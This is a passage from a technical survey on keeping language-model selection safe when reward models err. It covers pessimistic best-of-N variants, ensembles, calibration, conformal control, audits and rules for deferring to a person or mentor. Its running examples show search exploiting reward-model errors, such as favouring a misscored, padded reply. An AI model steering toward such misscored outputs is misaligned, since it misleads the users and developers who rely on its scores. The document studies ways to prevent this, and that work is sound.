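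Huang and colleagues note that a KL penalty can miss the best possible rate for every choice of κ. Suppose one-sixteenth of the baseline's replies are worth 0.1 and the rest are worth nothing. The reward model scores them all correctly except for one worthless reply in a million, which it scores 1. If κ is small enough for a KL penalty to favour the good replies strongly, the exponential weighting favours the misscored reply far more. The good replies never get more than 16% of the probability, so the regret is at least 0.084 for every κ. With a chi-squared penalty and κ = 0.00025, the regret is less than 0.001. Best-of-N with 100 candidates would also do well, since it would rarely draw the misscored reply.

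The proof of the general guarantee shows why this penalty counts as pessimism. By the coverage inequality, the new policy's predicted utility is too high by at most √(C′·ε²), where C′ is its coverage. The geometric mean of two positive numbers is never more than their average, so

√(C′·ε²) ≤ κC′/2 + ε²/(2κ).

The policy's true utility is therefore at least its predicted utility minus κC′/2 minus a constant. Maximizing the penalized score maximizes this lower bound. The comparator, a good policy with coverage C, has a penalized score no higher than the one we chose, and its predicted utility is too low by at most √(C·ε²). Putting these together, we get

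regret ≤ √(C·ε²) + κC/2 + ε²/(2κ).

The second term accounts for regret from staying too close to the baseline, and the third for regret from trusting the scores too much. They are equal when κ = ε/√C, which makes the regret at most 2√(C·ε²). This matches the lower bound for all methods up to a constant factor. A quantilizer has a bound of the same form, but only against policies that make no option more than 1/q times as likely as the baseline does, whereas the chi-squared penalty requires only average coverage to be small.

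### InferenceTimePessimism step by step

Nobody can list every reply a language model could write, so we can't calculate this policy directly. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from it approximately:

1. Draw N replies from the baseline and score them. Find the cut-off t at which the average of max(0, (û − t)/κ) over these replies is 1.
2. Give each reply the weight max(0, (û − t)/κ).
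3. Draw another N replies and go through them in order, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. Return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the baseline.

Suppose five replies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and κ = 0.12, which puts the cut-off at 0.6. The top two replies have weights of 1.67 and 3.33 and the other three have weights of zero, so the average weight is 1. If 1.0 is the highest possible score, the algorithm accepts a reply scoring 0.8 half the time and a reply scoring 1.0 every time. If the second batch has the same mix of scores, the algorithm returns a reply scoring 1.0 about two-thirds of the time. Doubling κ lowers the cut-off to 0.4, and the algorithm then returns replies scoring 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 with probabilities of one-sixth, one-third and one-half.

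More draws make the estimate of t more accurate and reduce the chance that the algorithm accepts nothing. The target policy depends only on κ, so the guarantee holds for any sufficiently large N. Performance can still fall as N grows if a small sample happened to do better than the guarantee, but it can't fall below the guarantee. In the jumper example with κ = 0.09 and unlimited draws, the average true utility is 1.85.

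The protection requires more computation. If utilities run from 0 to R, the number of draws must be at least a constant times (R/κ)·log(R/(κε)). In the earlier example, with R = 1, ε = 0.01 and C = 16, the right κ is 0.0025, and the algorithm needs about 4,200 draws if the constant is 1. The regret of the ideal policy is at most 0.08, compared with a bound of 0.37 for best-of-N with about 600 draws. Approximate sampling adds a further constant factor. Huang and colleagues also prove that any method needs on the order of 1/ε draws to reach the best rate.

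Their experiments compare the algorithm with best-of-N at 8,192 candidates. The table shows the change in accuracy for the language model Phi-3-Mini, as a percentage of its accuracy with a single draw. Each cell gives the result for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-N:

| Task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.9 / −5.6 | +5.6 / +4.1 | +12.0 / +12.1 | +12.4 / +13.1 |
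| MMLU, mathematics and chemistry | −0.7 / −5.6 | +14.3 / +7.6 | +24.5 / +25.4 | +21.1 / +16.2 |
| MATH | +3.4 / +3.3 | +18.4 / +15.4 | +41.5 / +41.7 | +26.7 / +21.7 |

Only the difference for OASST on GSM8K is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty, which is about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other tasks. The comparison also favours the new algorithm, because Huang and colleagues chose the best κ for it but fixed N at a large value for best-of-N. They suspect that the gains are small because best-of-N is already nearly optimal when every answer is either right or wrong.

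### Lower confidence bounds and ensembles

Both quantilizers and chi-squared penalties treat a reply as risky if the baseline rarely writes it. A lower confidence bound uses information about the individual prediction instead. Suppose that for each option x we know a margin a(x) such that the true utility is within a(x) of the prediction. We then pick the option with the highest û(x) − a(x). With b for the best option and c for the chosen one,

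u(b) − 2a(b) ≤ û(b) − a(b) ≤ û(c) − a(c) ≤ u(c),

so the regret is at most 2a(b). For the plug-in rule, the corresponding bound involves the largest error on any option. Here, only the uncertainty about the best option counts, and large errors elsewhere do no harm as long as the margins reflect them.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give the basic case of two options with almost equal predictions, where the slightly higher one is far more uncertain. If the predictions are 1.05 ± 1.0 and 1.00 ± 0.1, the plug-in rule picks the first option, while a rule that uses the lower confidence bound picks the second, because its bound is 0.90 and the first option's is 0.05. The second option isn't necessarily better on average. If both predictions are unbiased after shrinkage, the first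 is still better by 0.05 on average. Pessimism helps when we care more about the worst case, or when a search has selected options because of errors in their predictions.

One way to estimate the margin is to train several models, called an ensemble, and see how much their predictions differ. Barla and colleagues split the comparisons into separate parts and train a model on each using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to people's choices without training a separate reward model. The resulting change in a reply's probability serves as its predicted utility. Their method, PEPO, takes the lowest prediction in the ensemble for each reply.

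In effect, each reply's probability becomes proportional to the lowest probability any model gives it, after a correction for each model's overall level. Suppose one model gives replies A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, and another gives them 50%, 5% and 45%. If we ignore the correction, the lowest values are 50%, 5% and 5%, which rescale to 83%, 8% and 8%. To sample from this distribution, PEPO draws a reply from one of the models and accepts it with a probability equal to the reply's lowest value divided by the probability that model gives it. Here it accepts 60% of draws, and it needs more draws when the models agree less.

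Barla and colleagues prove that the amount of data PEPO needs depends on how well the data covers the policy PEPO is compared against, rather than every possible policy. The proof assumes a finite table of questions and replies. Unlike earlier methods with similar guarantees, PEPO doesn't need the probabilities with which the training replies were generated. Developers often lack these because the replies came from another company's model. The paper also reports that PEPO consistently outperforms DPO on language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

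### Caution

Training several reward models is expensive. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, propose a cheaper measure of uncertainty for best-of-N. They consider InferenceTimePessimism too conservative, because it penalizes unusual replies whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. (Block is an author of both papers.)

Their method, which they call caution, trains a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical replies from the language model. Training requires questions but no human judgements. The network should reproduce the features accurately for familiar replies and poorly for unfamiliar ones. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared reproduction error from each candidate's score and keeps the candidate with the highest result. The extra computation is of the same order as scoring the reply.

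Yu and colleagues tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and OASST, the weakest reward model in the table above. They trained the second network only on GSM8K questions and then used it on that task and on two others, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best N and then at N = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
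|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both (caution) | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution raised peak accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and nearly eliminated the decline at large N. The paper reports gains of 4.2% and 15.5%, but these are relative changes, and the 15.5% figure compares caution's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. When both are measured at N = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

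The other two tasks raise a doubt about what the penalty measures. On those tasks, choosing the most familiar candidate worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the reward model becoming unreliable on harder questions. In one of their GSM8K examples, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was long, wrong and not in the required format, and caution ranked it near the bottom. In another, caution's top choice was a short, correct answer in the right format, which the reward model had ranked 976th. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a preference for the usual format, which would not help when the best reply is an unusual one.

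The method also works less well when the second network learns too well. Larger networks reproduced the features more accurately but led to less accurate choices (78.4% to 80.2% at N = 512, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for smaller networks). A network that is too good also reproduces the features of unfamiliar replies, so its error no longer flags them. Reproducing the features of a random network, as an older method does, was much less effective. For a simplified case with linear rewards, the paper proves under fairly strong assumptions that caution's advantage over best-of-N grows at least in proportion to √log N.

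### Errors that every model shares

Comparing reward models can reveal only the errors they don't share. Suppose each of five reward models has an independent 10% chance of badly overrating the padded reply. The lowest of the five predictions is then too high only if all five models make the mistake, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening.

Suppose instead that all five models learn from annotators who prefer long replies. Each model scores the brief, stepwise and padded replies at about 2.0, 2.3 and 2.5, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of five such errors averages −0.12, so the pessimistic scores are about 1.88, 2.18 and 2.38. All three have dropped equally, and the padded reply still scores highest. Splitting the data among the models doesn't help, because every part contains the same bias, and adding more models only lowers all the scores a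 little further.

An ensemble can expose such a bias only if its models differ in ways that affect it. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had length biases in different directions because their developers had prepared the training data differently. An ensemble of these models would score long replies inconsistently and therefore penalize them, including the good ones. It would still not protect against a bias that all the models shared.

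Caution has a similar weakness. If the language model often writes padded replies, the second network learns to reproduce their features, and the penalty on them is small. Rules based on coverage have the same problem. If the baseline writes padded replies 40% of the time, a policy that always gives them has a coverage of only 2.5. In that case, the reward model's mean squared error is large, so the guarantees are weak. A developer who doesn't know that the error is large will set the penalty too low.

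### Choosing q and κ

To choose q, a developer needs an upper limit k on how much the reward model overrates the baseline's options on average. If the reward model never underrates an option, the guaranteed true utility is the quantilizer's average score minus k/q, and she can pick the q that maximizes this guarantee. To choose κ, she needs the typical error ε and the coverage C of the policy she hopes to match. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that she may know neither, but point out that even if she knew both, no choice of N would give best-of-N the same guarantee.

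In the jumper example, the reward model overrates 1% of replies by 2.0, so k is 0.02 and ε is 0.2. The policy that always gives the brief reply has C = 5. The next table shows the average true utility when the developer estimates the error correctly and when her estimate is wrong by a factor of ten:

| Estimate of k or ε | q | Quantilizer | κ | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too small | 1% | 0.50 | 0.009 | 1.13 |
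| Correct | 21% | 1.93 | 0.09 | 1.85 |
| Ten times too large | 100% | 1.59 | 0.9 | 1.62 |

If the developer overestimates the error, she loses most of the benefit of the reward model and ends up with roughly the baseline. Underestimating it is much worse, because with the quantilizer she always recommends hot water while believing she has guaranteed a utility of 2.3.

The general bound for the chi-squared penalty depends less on whether κ is too large or too small. If κ is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the bound roughly triples, from 0.08 to 0.24. At a factor of 100, it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing when utilities run from 0 to 1.

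A developer could estimate the error by having experts carefully judge a random sample of the baseline's replies. But the padded reply appears only once in 100 times, so a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of leaving it out, and the developer would then find no errors in the reward model. A sample of 300 lowers that chance to 5%. Even if the sample includes the padded reply, experts who share the annotators' liking for long replies would not count it as an error.

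## Calibrated predictions: when to act on them and when to ask a person

Staying close to a baseline sacrifices utility when the predictions are good. A developer doesn't need this caution if the predictions are calibrated, but reward models are rarely fully calibrated. So we also need rules for partly calibrated predictions, and a way to decide when to ask a person instead.

### Why the plug-in rule is best

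Suppose a decision has several options. Take all the cases in which the reward model gives the same list of predictions, one for each option. Full calibration means that in these cases the average true utility of every option equals its prediction. A rule that sees only the predictions can't tell the cases apart, so suppose it picks option a in all of them. Then

average u(a) = û(a), by calibration,

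û(a) ≤ the highest û on the list = average u of the plug-in rule's choice.

The same is true of every list, so no rule that uses only the predictions has a higher average utility than the plug-in rule. Choosing at random between options doesn't help, because it only averages their predictions. The option the plug-in rule picks also has, on average, the utility predicted for it, so the optimizer's curse disappears, as it did with the shrunk predictions for the 100 options.

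Calibrated predictions can still be useless for choosing. Suppose that for half of all questions a short answer is worth 0.8 and a detailed one 0.2, and for the other half they are worth 0.1 and 0.9. A model that ignores the question and always predicts 0.45 for the short answer and 0.55 for the detailed one is fully calibrated. The plug-in rule then always gives the detailed answer and averages 0.55, while a perfect model would average 0.85. Simeone (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that calibration makes the plug-in rule optimal only on average. In this example, the rule has a regret of 0.6 on every question that needed a short answer.

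### Why full calibration is hard

To check full calibration, a developer must group cases by the whole list of predictions. If she rounds each prediction to one of ten levels, two options give 100 possible lists and six give a million, which would require 50 million judgements at 50 judged cases per list. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the data needed to calibrate an existing model without making it less accurate grows exponentially with the number of quantities it predicts. Developers therefore usually check much less. According to Simeone, the most common measure for classifiers considers only the model's confidence in its top answer, and its value depends on how the analyst divides the predictions into bins.

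Calibrating each option separately is far easier, but it doesn't justify the plug-in rule. Suppose the following four lists are equally common:

| Predictions for A and B | Average true utilities of A and B | Plug-in rule gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 4 |

When the model predicts 2 for A, A is worth 0 half the time and 4 half the time, which averages 2. When it predicts 1, A is worth 1 on average. The same holds for B, so the predictions for each option are calibrated on their own. But the plug-in rule, which picks the option with the higher prediction, averages only 1, while picking the option with the lower prediction would average 2.

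### A game against the worst case

Kiyani and colleagues describe partial calibration using a set of tests. Each test assigns a weight to every prediction, and a model passes if its weighted errors average to zero. A model that passes every test of this kind is fully calibrated. If the only test gives all predictions the same weight, a model passes whenever its average prediction equals the average outcome.

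They then imagine a game in which the decision maker chooses a rule that maps predictions to options. An opponent then chooses the average true utilities that go with each prediction, to make the rule do as badly as possible while the model still passes its tests. By a minimax theorem, the value of this game is the same if the opponent moves first. The decision maker then knows the averages and picks the best option for them. The best policy therefore uses the opponent's worst-case averages as an adjusted forecast and responds to that instead of the original prediction. If two options tie under the adjusted forecast, the decision maker may have to choose between them at random.

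To find the adjusted forecast, we choose for each prediction the averages that minimize

(utility of the best option) + (a price for each test × the forecast's contribution to that test),

with the prices set so that the model passes every test overall. For a finite number of tests, standard optimization software can do this quickly. The theory assumes a limited set of options and a decision maker who cares about average utility.

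Suppose an assistant can either send a reply or give a link to a help page known to be worth 0.55. Replies are worth between 0 and 1, and the reward model predicts 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 equally often. The plug-in rule sends the replies with predictions of 0.7 and 0.9 and otherwise gives the link. The guarantees depend on what the developer knows:

| What the developer knows | Best policy | Its guaranteed average | Plug-in rule's guaranteed average |
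|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the errors | Always give the link | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| Predictions are right on average overall | Always send the reply | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| Predictions are right on average among sent replies and among unsent ones | Plug-in rule | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Predictions are fully calibrated | Plug-in rule | 0.675 | 0.675 |

In the second row, the opponent can set the average value of the replies that the plug-in rule sends to 0.2 and of those it withholds to 1.0. The overall average is still 0.6, as predicted, but the plug-in rule earns only (0.2 + 0.55)/2 = 0.375. Sending every reply earns 0.6 however the opponent distributes the errors. The adjusted forecast for every reply is also 0.6, which is more than 0.55, so the best policy is to send them all.

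### Decision calibration

The third row of the table is an example of decision calibration. A model is decision calibrated if, for each option, its predictions are right on average among the cases where the plug-in rule picks that option. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the plug-in rule then has the best possible guarantee, and that this remains true if the model also passes further tests.

Whatever averages the opponent chooses, the replies that the rule sends must be worth 0.8 on average, so the rule earns (0.8 + 0.55)/2 = 0.675. Replies predicted at 0.7 might really be worth 1.0 and those predicted at 0.9 only 0.6, but the rule sends both kinds, so only their average matters. No rule can guarantee more than 0.675, because the predictions might be exactly right, and then no rule could earn more. The proof uses only the average utility of the chosen options, which we can check by judging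 the replies that users actually receive.

A developer with six options now has to check six groups of cases instead of a million. She can also calibrate one model for several decision makers by combining their tests. If there are m options and each test is within ε of zero, the plug-in rule's guarantee falls short of the best one by at most m·ε times a constant that depends on the scale of the utilities. In the example this constant is 1, so if both tests are off by 0.02, the difference is at most 0.04.

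The plug-in rule has the best guarantee, but another rule may get a better result. Although the withheld replies are worth 0.4 on average, those predicted at 0.5 could be worth 0.8 and those predicted at 0.3 nothing. A rule that sent the replies predicted at 0.5 would then do better, but the developer can't know this from the tests. Decision calibration also applies only to a particular set of options. If the help page improves to a value of 0.75, the plug-in rule sends only the replies predicted at 0.9. These might be worth 0.6, and the developer's tests don't rule this out.

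Training often gives a network a weaker property than calibration. If the network's last layer is linear and the developer has fully minimized its squared error, its errors average zero when weighted by its predictions. In the example, the best policy then always sends replies predicted at 0.9 and sends each of the others with probability û/0.9. This policy guarantees 0.64, compared with 0.51 for the plug-in rule. If the predictions are correct, it still earns 0.64, while the plug-in rule earns 0.675.

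Kiyani and colleagues tested a policy of this kind on two datasets. On the first, which involved choosing staffing levels for a bike-sharing scheme, the plug-in rule scored 0.474 on ordinary test data and the robust policy scored 0.463. When they changed the outcomes to lower the plug-in rule's score as much as the known calibration allowed, the plug-in rule scored 0.393 and the robust policy 0.412. Results on the second dataset, which covered house prices, were similar. The differences are small and the worst cases are artificial, so the experiments mainly show that a policy can be made robust in this way with little loss on ordinary data.

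### Adjusting caution after each loss

Calibration on past data is little help if the questions keep changing. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) propose a different approach in *Conformal Decision Theory*. A single setting λ controls how far a rule trusts the predictions, with larger values making it bolder. After each decision we observe a loss between 0 and 1 and update the setting:

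new λ = old λ + η × (target loss − observed loss),

where η is a step size. Losses below the target make the rule bolder, and losses above it make the rule more cautious.

If we add up the updates over T decisions, the intermediate values of λ cancel, which gives

average loss = target + (first λ − last λ)/(ηT).

The average loss can therefore stay far above the target only if λ keeps falling. The theorem rules this out by assuming that some setting is safe, in the sense that if λ stays at or below it for K decisions in a row, the average loss over those decisions is no more than the target. It follows that λ can never fall more than Kη below the safe setting, and so

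average loss ≤ target + ((first λ − safe λ)/η + K)/T.

This holds for any sequence of questions and predictions, even one that an adversary has chosen.

Suppose an assistant sends a reply if the predicted chance that it is bad is below λ, and otherwise asks a person. Sending a bad reply has a loss of 1, and everything else has a loss of 0. The target for the average loss is 5%, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0.3. At λ = 0 the assistant sends nothing, so this setting is safe with K = 1. Each decision without a loss raises λ by 0.005 and each bad reply sent lowers it by 0.095, so one bad reply reverses the increase from 19 decisions without a loss. The bound on the average loss is 25% after 20 decisions and falls to 5.4% after 1,000.

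None of this protects a single decision. After 950 decisions without a loss, λ is 5.05. The assistant could then send 43 bad replies in a row, even if the reward model gave each a 99% chance of being bad, and the average loss would still be 4.3%. Capping λ at 1 prevents this and leaves the bound intact, but the assistant could still send six bad replies in a row if each had a predicted 50% chance of being bad. The losses can also all fall on one group of users, such as people who ask about medicines, if the assistant nearly always gets those questions wrong and questions about laundry right.

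The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the decisions are useful, as Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an assistant that always asks a person has no loss. The method requires someone to observe the loss after each reply, which is difficult if the harm appears much later or the user never reports it.

Their robot experiment shows that keeping a safe average distance doesn't rule out a collision. A simulated robot had to cross a busy junction while staying an average of at least 2 metres from the nearest pedestrian. It crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at the three larger step sizes, but at the smallest it hit someone, even though its average distance was 3.3 metres. A planner that ignored pedestrians crossed in under 9 seconds but also hit someone, and the most cautious planner never arrived.

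### When to ask a person

If the predictions are calibrated, asking a person is another option. Its utility is that of the person's choice minus the utility lost by asking, and the plug-in rule asks whenever that utility is the highest. If the developer knows only that every prediction is within ε of the truth, she can act when the option with the highest predicted utility leads the next by more than 2ε, and otherwise ask. If the lead is g, acting has a regret of at most 2ε − g. If asking reduces utility by a, she can keep the worst-case loss on every question at or below a by acting only when g is at least 2ε − a.

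Suppose ε is 0.25, asking costs 0.08 and the person always picks the best option. Of 1,000 questions, 300 have a predicted lead of 0.1, 300 a lead of 0.3 and 400 a lead of 0.6. Labelled cases show that acting has an average regret of 0.15, 0.05 and 0 in these groups. The total losses are:

| Rule | Expected loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always act | 60 | 180 |
| Always ask | 80 | 80 |
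| Ask if the lead is below 2ε | 48 | 48 |
| Ask only if the average regret exceeds the cost | 39 | 84 |

The last rule asks only about the 300 questions with a lead of 0.1. It does best if the labelled cases are representative, whereas the 2ε rule does best if the developer trusts only the limit on the error. If the loss from asking were 0.2 per question, always acting would have the lowest expected loss, and the 2ε rule would lose 120. The person's mistakes add to the loss from asking, and a person who shares the annotators' preference for long replies would not correct the choice of the padded reply.

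### A deferral margin for learned predictors

An agent that takes many actions in a row may also have to decide when to hand over control. In a proposed design called Golden Handcuffs, the agent defers to a mentor when even its best plan has a low expected value. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines what happens to such a rule when the agent predicts its environment with a learned model instead of an ideal one.

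Let V be the value of the best plan under the ideal model, and suppose the ideal rule defers when V is at or below a threshold θ. The total return lies between −L and 1. Under any plan the agent considers, the learned model's probability for any event is off by at most b. An error of b in the probabilities can change an expected return by at most b times the width of its range, which is L + 1. The agent may also fail to find its best plan, and so underestimate that plan's value by up to ζ. The learned value V̂ therefore satisfies

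V − (L + 1)b − ζ ≤ V̂ ≤ V + (L + 1)b.

It follows that the ideal and learned rules are guaranteed to agree if V is more than (L + 1)b + ζ away from the threshold. And if the agent defers whenever V̂ is at or below θ + (L + 1)b, it defers in every case where the ideal rule would.

Suppose returns run from −4 to 1, b is 0.02, ζ is 0.05 and θ is 0.3. The two rules agree if V is below 0.15 or above 0.45, and the conservative rule defers at learned values up to 0.40, a margin of 0.10 above θ. If the worst return were −99 instead, the margin would be 2, and the agent would always defer because no value can exceed 1.

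The value of b depends on how well training covered the situations the agent enters. Suwandi proves that b is at most δ + √(0.35·r·D), where D is the learned model's average KL divergence from the ideal model in training, measured in bits. The agent visits most situations at most r times as often as the training policy did, and δ is the chance that it enters a situation that exceeds this limit. With D = 0.0001, r = 10 and δ = 0.001, b is about 0.02. But after a sequence of events that occurred in only 1% of training episodes, D can be 100 times larger. If r and δ stay the same, b rises to about 0.19 and the margin to 0.94, so the conservative rule again always defers. Suwandi also proves by example that this increase for rare histories is sometimes unavoidable.

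The result assumes that the agent knows how to evaluate outcomes. If the agent uses a reward model whose estimate of the total return may be off by up to ε, the margin must grow by ε as well.

Deferring at the right times also doesn't make the agent's other actions safe. Suppose two environments are equally likely, and action A succeeds only in the first while action B succeeds only in the second. Both actions have an ideal value of 0.5, which is above the deferral threshold, and the ideal agent breaks the tie in favour of A. A tiny error makes the learned agent prefer B. Neither agent defers, but in the first environment the learned agent always fails and the ideal agent never does.

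### How search breaks calibration

Developers usually measure calibration on single replies from the baseline. If a rule searches among many candidates, the predictions for the replies it picks can be miscalibrated, even if the language model and the reward model stay the same.

Suppose half of all questions are easy and every candidate answer to them is right, while the other half are hard and every candidate is wrong. The reward model gives 90% confidence to nine in ten answers to easy questions and to one in ten answers to hard ones, and 10% confidence to the rest. Its confidence in single answers is calibrated, because nine in ten of the answers given 90% are right, as are one in ten of those given 10%.

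The rule for deferring to a person can fail when the assistant searches over many candidates. Suppose it draws 16, takes the one with the highest confidence, and sends it if that confidence is 90%. Otherwise it asks a person. At least one candidate reaches 90% on almost every easy question, but also on 81% of the hard ones. Only 55% of the answers it sends are right, although each has a stated confidence of 90%. It also asks a person about only 9% of questions, down from 50% when it drew a single answer.

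The 100 options avoided this problem because their utilities were independent, whereas the utilities of answers to the same question all depend on how hard it is. Full calibration on the list of all 16 scores would also avoid it, because a single high score among the 16 suggests a hard question.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026), a paper on models trained to make calibrated decisions, reports the same effect in practice. Its nine-billion-parameter verifier chose among candidate answers, and among chosen answers with a stated confidence of 80% to 90%, accuracy fell as the number of candidates rose. With 16 candidates, stated confidence in the chosen answers was too high in 111 of 113 pairings of answering model and verifier, although the developers had calibrated confidence on individual answers. When they set the thresholds using chosen answers, they found no such cases.

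A larger search also relies on less of the calibration data. With 100 candidates, the chosen one is in the top 1% of the baseline's scores 63% of the time, but only about ten of 1,000 randomly chosen labels fall there. *Whether or Where?* proves that best-of-N can get worse with more candidates only if average true utility starts to fall somewhere in this upper tail as scores rise. In the paper's real candidate sets, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. Checking calibration in the tail on held-out data reliably predicted where limiting N would help.

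### Auditing with fresh labels

The most direct check is to have people judge a sample of the options the rule chose. In the jumper example with 30 candidates, if the developer labels ten of the replies that best-of-N chose, the chance of missing every padded reply is 5%. With random baseline replies, the developer needed 300 labels to get the chance that low.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes such an audit for automated judges of language models. For each policy, the developer tests whether the trusted label minus the calibrated score averages zero. If it doesn't, she recalibrates the scores for that policy or makes no claim about its absolute quality. She repeats the test on fresh batches of labels, because the relationship between scores and quality can drift.

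Suppose the assistant with 16 candidates sends 200 answers at 90% confidence, and people find that 110 are right. The gap is 35 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.5, so the miscalibration is obvious. Smaller gaps need many more labels to detect. If the labels have a standard deviation of 0.4, detecting a gap of 0.05 80% of the time requires about 500 labels.

Errors can cancel and average to zero, so the developer should run the test separately for each action and for each user group that matters. She also needs to label some rejected candidates, because labels on chosen replies can't show whether the rule rejected better ones.

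Choosing between policies by their audit results brings back the optimizer's curse. Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 5%, and a developer tests 20 policies, each with a true failure rate of 6%, using 200 separate labels for each. Each policy has about a one in three chance of appearing acceptable, so at least one almost certainly will. The developer should therefore check the chosen policy on labels that weren't used to choose it.

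*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing a policy before collecting any labels on it. The method starts with a baseline policy known to be safe and weights each of its labelled outcomes by p′(x)/p(x), the ratio of the new policy's probability to the baseline's. The weighted average loss estimates the new policy's risk. To avoid favouring policies whose risk the data happens to understate, the method starts with a strict cap on this ratio and loosens it step by step for as long as the estimated risk, with a safety adjustment, stays within the user's limit. The paper proves that this controls the average risk with a finite amount of data.

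The old labels must still include enough of the replies that the new policy gives. In the jumper example with 30 candidates, the new policy is about 26 times as likely as the baseline to give the padded reply. Among 300 old labels, about three are for padded replies, and each gets a weight of about 26. If by chance the sample contains none, the estimated risk of recommending hot water is zero, however the developer reweights the other labels.

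## Combining a prediction with a rule that ignores it

The rules so far require some evidence about the errors, such as a limit on their size, a sample of labels or the losses from earlier decisions. A developer with a new reward model may have none of these. Research on algorithms with predictions offers guarantees for this case. The algorithms usually start with a rule that ignores the prediction and whose worst-case performance is known, then let the prediction influence that rule to a limited degree. The proofs give one bound for correct predictions (consistency) and another for arbitrarily wrong ones (robustness). Neither bound requires an assumption about how often the predictions are correct.

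### Renting or buying skis

The standard example is again the skier who can rent for 1 dollar a day or buy, now for 100 dollars. As we saw, she risks paying any multiple of the optimum if she follows the forecast completely, and at most twice the optimum if she ignores it. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, give a rule that lies between the two. It has a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, with smaller values meaning more trust. If the skis cost b dollars, the skier

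- buys at the start of day λb if the forecast is b days or more, and
- buys at the start of day b/λ if the forecast is shorter.

She rounds both days up, and if she stops skiing before the day comes, she never buys.

With λ = 0.5, she buys on day 50 after a long forecast and on day 200 after a short one. If the long forecast is right, she pays 49 dollars in rent and 100 for the skis, which is 1.49 times the optimum of 100. If it is wrong and she stops skiing on day 50, she has still paid 149 dollars, which is 2.98 times the 50 dollars that renting throughout would have cost. If a short forecast is right, she only rents, which is optimal. If it is wrong and she skis for 5,000 days, she pays 299 dollars, or 2.99 times the optimum, whereas the plug-in rule would have cost her 5,000.

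When the forecast is right, she pays at most b + λb, and the ratio is at most 1 + λ. A wrong long forecast does the most harm if she stops skiing on the day she buys. She has then paid at most b + λb when λb would have been enough, a ratio of 1 + 1/λ. A wrong short forecast does the most harm if she keeps skiing until she buys. She then pays at most b + b/λ instead of b, which is also a ratio of 1 + 1/λ. For λ = 0.5, the ratio is at most 1.5 when the forecast is right and 3 when it is wrong. For λ = 0.1, these limits are 1.1 and 11. At λ = 1, both are 2, and the forecast no longer affects when she buys.

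*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) showed that, apart from rounding, no rule without random choices can improve one of these ratios without worsening the other. To see why, suppose the forecast is for a very long season. The skier must buy by about day λb to keep the ratio at 1 + λ when the forecast is right. But if she stops skiing on the day she buys, the ratio is at least 1 + 1/λ.

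Kumar and colleagues also give a rule that does better on average by drawing the day of purchase at random, with later days more likely. For expensive skis and a worst-case ratio of 3, its average ratio is about 1.22 instead of 1.5 when the forecast is right. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) shows that the trade-off remains even when the forecast gives a probability for every length of season. Up to constant factors, any rule that loses only √b dollars when these probabilities are right can lose b·log b dollars when they are wrong.

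The skier has to choose λ before she knows how wrong the forecast is. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii suggest a small λ for someone highly confident in the predictions and a larger one for someone risk-averse. They also describe a problem in which bad predictions do little harm. To find a book on a sorted shelf, we can start at the predicted position and move away in growing steps until we have passed the book, then search the interval in between. This takes about 2·log₂(error) comparisons. On a shelf of 1,000 books, a guess that is off by 4 takes about 4 comparisons and one that is off by 500 takes about 18, while ordinary binary search takes about 10.

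### Mixing two ways of choosing

When we choose among options by predicted value, the simplest combination is a coin toss. With probability p, we follow the prediction. Otherwise, we use a safe rule that ignores it and secures at least a share c of the best available value. If the prediction is right, following it gets the whole of the best value, and our average share is at least

p + (1 − p)c.

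If the prediction is useless, following it may get nothing, and only the safe rule contributes:

(1 − p)c.

With p = c = ½, the combined rule guarantees at least 75% of the best value on average when the prediction is right and 25% when it is useless. Always following the prediction guarantees 100% and 0% in those cases, and ignoring it guarantees 50% in both.

For the three replies about the jumper, a random pick can serve as the safe rule. If we keep the zero point of the original utilities, it gets 1.33 on average, or 67% of the best reply's 2.0. If we follow the scores half the time and pick at random otherwise, we get 83% of the best value on average with accurate scores and 46% with the length-biased scores. The 46% is more than the guaranteed 33% because the padded reply is still worth 0.5.

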